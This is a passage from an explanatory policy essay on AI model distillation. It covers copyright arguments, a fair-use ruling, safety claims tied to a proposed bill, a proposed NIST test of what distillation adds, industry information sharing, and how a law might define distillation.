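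The companies' positions on training data are hard to reconcile with calling distillation theft. In 2023, Anthropic told the U.S. Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works was lawful because the model analyses them for a purpose unrelated to their expression. In a case brought by music publishers, it argued that it couldn't license enough text "at any price". A distiller could make much the same argument about Claude's answers, and those answers have weaker copyright protection than the songs.

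But the law may treat both situations consistently. In a lawsuit by authors that Anthropic later settled, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but building a library from pirated copies was not. How Anthropic acquired the books mattered more than the training. If courts took the same approach to distillation, they would penalise a lab that used stolen cards but not Thinking Machines.

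Safety is another argument for stricter rules. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, says that H.R. 8283 would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. According to the House report, an open-weight model by Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power. If distillation contributed much to that ability, the public has a stronger interest in stopping it than it would if this were only a dispute between competitors.

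Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes. He proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body within NIST, test whether distillation adds dangerous abilities that a developer couldn't get from existing open-weight models. One of his reasons is that Anthropic had attributed only a small number of exchanges to DeepSeek in February. That reason is out of date, because the September figure was about 80 times as high. But neither figure measures what the models gained, so the test is still needed.

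Both sides could support measures against disguised access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation attempts, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sokhansanj wants the government to assure them that sharing this information won't violate antitrust law. He cites an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it.

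The definition of distillation will matter in any new law. Hansen describes it as something an AI company does "using false accounts", which fits the reported campaigns, but the technique doesn't require false accounts. If the AI Cyber Defense Act passes, NIST will have to decide what counts as distillation. A definition based on disguised access would cover a lab that returns after a ban, while one based on training with another model's outputs would also cover Inkling.
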